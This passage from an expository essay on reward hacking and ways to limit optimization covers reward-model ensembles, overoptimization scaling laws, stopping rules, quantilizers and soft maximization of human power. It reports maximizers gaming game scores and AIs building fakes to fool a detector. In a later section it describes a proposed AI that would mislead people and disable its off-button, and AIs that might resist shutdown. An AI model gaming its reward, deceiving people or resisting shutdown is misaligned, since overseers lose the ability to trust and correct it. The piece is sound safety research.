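| Five with separate origins | 90.0% |

Even in the ensemble with separate origins, all five reward models shared the biases behind the following changes. About 8% of the answers in one set of training data were lists, but after training on the ensemble's score, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all be confidently wrong about examples far from the training data.

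This is stronger evidence about real human preferences than the experiment by Coste and colleagues, who treated a reward model's scores as the truth. If that model had scored lists too highly, they would have counted the extra lists as an improvement.

Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more varied or reduce the computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that share one network among several scoring components, average the parameters of several reward models, or send each question to specialized components. It notes that specialized components generally increase the computation needed for each answer.

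Five agency detectors trained on the same videos of animals would probably have the same blind spots about digital minds. Detectors that work in different ways should share fewer, as the two kinds of brain recording seemed to when doctors used them to look for awareness in unresponsive patients. But designers can measure how much the blind spots overlap only on cases they already understand, and the optimizer will search among cases they don't understand.

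### Stopping before the true value falls

Designers can also limit how hard the AI optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives formulas for what happens as optimization increases. The researchers again used a large reward model as the truth and optimized for the scores of smaller ones. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gain in true quality from picking the best of $n$ answers was close to

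$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and the gain from training was close to $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and both formulas rise and then fall.

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true quality peaks when the AI picks the best of about 150 answers. The gain has disappeared by the time it picks the best of about 24 million. The researchers chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved true quality. A penalty for departing from the original behaviour worked much like stopping early.

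Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is. The researchers could locate it because they had a stand-in for the truth, but designers of an agency detector would see only the detector's score, which would keep rising past the peak.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) propose a stopping rule that doesn't require seeing the true reward. They trained agents in many small simulated worlds on rewards that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased.

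Their explanation is geometrical. A hiker wants to go in some direction within 30 degrees of north but doesn't know which. Walking north always brings some progress. Then the hiker reaches a wall and can only follow it, in a direction 70 degrees east of north. This still leads slightly north, but if the right direction was 30 degrees west of north, the hiker is now going slightly backwards. North represents the proxy, and the wall represents a limit on what the agent can do.

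If the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, the rule is to stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{the proxy's size}),$$

where the proxy's size is the fastest rate at which it could rise if nothing were in the way. For the hiker, $\sin 30° = 0.5$, and each step along the wall leads only 0.34 of a step north, so the hiker should stop. Along a wall 50 degrees from north, each step leads 0.64 of a step north and every possible right direction still gets some progress, so the hiker can continue.

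The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments. It also lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the world, because it stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward might fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. The guarantee fails if the designers underestimate $\theta$, and expert judgements of familiar situations may give a poor estimate of $\theta$ for a detector that has never been exposed to the fakes a powerful AI could build.

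### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another limit, the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$, such as the actions people ordinarily take in some situation. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random in proportion to how often people take it. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1% of ordinary actions.

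The actions it keeps originally had a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer multiplies each one's probability by $1/q$ to make them add up to one. An action on the borderline may get less. The probability of any action $a$ is therefore at most

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Suppose people build a fake in one decision in a million. Even if the detector gives fakes the highest scores of all, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ builds one in at most

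$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.01} = 10^{-4},$$

or one decision in ten thousand. A maximizer would build one whenever it could. But over 100,000 decisions, the quantilizer might still build ten fakes on average, compared with 0.1 for an AI that just imitated people. Ten harmless sculptures wouldn't matter much, but if one of the fakes was a factory that made more fakes, a single one might be enough.

The designers also have to decide what counts as one decision. If people take each of a plan's six steps 10% of the time, independently of the others, they carry out the whole plan once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chose each step separately could take all six with certainty. Choosing among complete plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm,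 but assumes that the hidden harms of different decisions are independent. An AI that moved one step closer to building a fake factory with each decision would violate this assumption.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when quantilizers have a useful guarantee. Suppose the score overrates ordinary actions by at most $k$ on average and never underrates any action by more than $c$. The true value $V$ of what a quantilizer does then satisfies

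$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[S] - \frac{k + (1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

Quantilizers protect better against fakes than against missed patients. If the detector never underrates anything, $c$ is zero and the loss is at most $k/q$. But a detector that misses Cora underrates every plan that helps her. Suppose half of all ordinary plans give her 10 points of well-being and the other half take 10 away to benefit Ann. The detector misses both effects on Cora, and its errors average out to zero. The plans that harm Cora score higher because they benefit Ann, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always chooses one of them. With $k = 0$ and $c = 10$, the formula gives a maximum loss of 10 points, and the actual loss is 10 points.

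Carey also tested quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing three simple games:

| Game | What the score rewarded | How a maximizer exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| A car between two hills | Moving right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| A hopping robot | Leaning forward | Leaned over and fell |
| Pinball | Points | Trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely |

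The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only with $q = 0.01$. In the other two games they did slightly worse. This may be partly because they had only a limited number of recordings and imperfect copies of the behavior in them. Pinball was the only game in which the theory guaranteed anything, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the guarantee works in practice.

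### Proxies that correlate with the truth

In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan explain how accurate a proxy must be for a given amount of optimization. They say reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy, but optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than that policy does.

For a single decision, the central result is easy to derive. Measure the score $S$ and the true value $V$ in standard deviations above their ordinary averages, and let $r$ be their correlation, which must be positive. The score is then $r$ times the true value, plus an error that doesn't correlate with it. How far an AI can raise the average error depends on how far its policy $\pi$ departs from ordinary behaviour $D$:

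$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{D(a)} - 1.$$

For a quantilizer, $\chi^2$ is at most $1/q - 1$, or 99 when $q = 0.01$. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of them average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.99, the formula guarantees that the true value rises by at least 1.27 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, which would look excellent in a test, the bound is negative, so the AI might do worse than ordinary behaviour.

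Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing $\chi^2$ divergence rather than Kullback–Leibler divergence, because $\chi^2$ rises sharply when an AI exploits rare, heavy-tailed errors that a Kullback–Leibler penalty can miss. Designers would still have to know how well the detector's reward correlates with the true reward across all ordinary behaviour, including the long-term effects of that behaviour.

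### Softly maximizing human power

An AI can also favour actions with higher scores without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine this with a measure of what people are able to achieve. It is an earlier paper than the one with their formula for a whole population. The AI doesn't try to infer anyone's actual goals, which spares it the problem of working out what Dan wants. Instead, it considers every goal $g$ that a person might have, estimates the probability $v_g$ that the person could achieve it, and calculates

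$$W = \log_2 \sum_g v_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham choose $\zeta = 2$ to favour reliable options. Two options that always work then give a person one bit of power, while four that each work half the time give zero. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, nobody becomes a utility monster by wanting one thing more intensely. The AI also assumes that people make mistakes and expect the worst from it unless it has made a commitment, so it has a reason to make commitments and keep its help simple.

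The AI chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$L(a)^{-\beta},$$

where $L(a)$ is a positive number that falls as the people's long-term power rises. With the paper's value of $\beta = 5$, an action with $L = 1$ is 32 times as likely as one with $L = 2$.

In the test, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid. The AI didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce useful help. But the test included only one person and no fakes, so it doesn't show how the AI would treat a population or respond to a flaw in its measure.

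Soft maximization gives weaker protection against large errors than a quantilizer does. If a fake lowered $L$ from 1 to 0.1, the AI would be 100,000 times as likely to choose the fake as the honest action. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes an action at most 100 times as likely as it ordinarily is, however high the action's score. Soft maximization also depends on how the designers list the actions. If the list includes a million slightly different ways of doing something mediocre, the AI may be more likely to choose one of them than the one good action.

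Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their AI would do in simple situations. It would ask people to confirm irreversible commands. In one example, where the person made mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask twice. But it might mislead people about one another if this helped them cooperate, and it would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent attempts to break the whole approach.

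Forethought, a research organization, has proposed limiting AIs in a different way, by making them averse to risk, so that each additional gain is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI might accept a modest, certain payment instead of gambling on a takeover. Forethought has said that the proposal is similar in spirit to quantilization but differs in several ways. Risk aversion would discourage an AI from building fakes if it wasn't sure the detector would accept them, but it would do little to stop an AI that had already checked.

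### The costs of limiting an AI

A quantilizer's limit on bad actions applies equally to brilliant ones. If people would find a cure for some cancer once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ finds it at most once in ten million. Designers could allow a higher rate by lowering $q$, but that would weaken the limit on fakes by the same factor.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers are unlikely to be a worthwhile safety measure because they restrict all of an AI's planning, including plans that aren't dangerous. It makes the same objection to satisficers, which take the first action whose score passes a threshold. The paper is more favourable to training that ignores consequences beyond a limited period. This can keep an AI as good at short tasks while stopping it from learning elaborate schemes to exploit its reward. But the AI would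 also have no reason to plan for children or future generations, so people or another system would have to do the long-term planning.

All methods that keep an AI close to ordinary behaviour need ordinary behaviour to be safe. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where designers can get a distribution they can trust. Human behaviour is a poor source for that distribution when the AI's decisions affect beings that people often ignore or harm. If 1% of ordinary decisions harm octopuses, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could harm them in every decision without exceeding its limit. Ordinary behaviour also provides few examples of how to treat a digital mind.

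Competition is another difficulty. If one company's AI picks from the best 1% of ordinary actions and a rival's AI searches without limits, customers may choose the rival's product because it works better, and the first company will be tempted to lower $q$. If the unlimited AI can also acquire resources, the limited one may not be able to protect the people it serves. Limiting only the dangerous parts of an AI's work would reduce this handicap. An AI might search freely for better battery designs but choose cautiously among plans that create new minds or change people's wants. But the designers would have to know which plans do this, and even a battery factory might displace octopuses that the detector misses.

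### Whether an AI should maximize an evaluator at all

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) that building an AI to seek high ratings from an evaluator is a mistake from the start. Such an AI has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates, so its designers have to make the evaluator robust against the AI they built. Turner thinks they should instead aim for an AI that cares about what the evaluator was supposed to measure.

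A father who wants his daughter to be happy uses his own judgement to compare schools, but he doesn't look for the brochure that would best convince him she was happy. If he noticed that a plan worked only by fooling him, he would reject it, because fooling him wouldn't make her happy. An AI that cared about Cora in this way might use an agency detector to find people who needed help, without treating the detector's output as the goal.

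One reply is that any AI that compares plans must judge them somehow. If it searches billions of plans and picks the one it judges best, it will tend to pick one that it overrates, however sincerely it cares. Turner's AI has an advantage here because, unlike a score-maximizer, it would have a reason to learn about its errors and to avoid searching in ways that bring them out. But nobody knows how much this would help with mistakes that the AI can't recognize, such as a false belief about which digital minds are moral patients.

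A more serious reply is that nobody knows how to reliably make an AI care about patients. Designers would probably train it by rewarding some of its behaviour, and they would need an evaluator to decide what to reward. An evaluator used only in training would have to judge fewer unusual cases than one a powerful AI consults for every plan. But the AI might still learn to care about the evaluator's approval or some other feature of the training situations.

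*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* also rejects maximization and proposes avoiding utility functions. It argues that quantilization only partly avoids maximization because a quantilizer still ranks actions by a proxy utility function.

Avoiding maximization may not be enough if the AI's goal conflicts with what people want. An AI that wanted exactly ten billion satisfied agents would not need an eleventh billion, but it might resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it finished. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers among other decision rules, so the concern it raises is not limited to maximizers. An AI that cared about people might let them switch it off, but only if its training had worked, and designers would want to find out whether it had while they still could.
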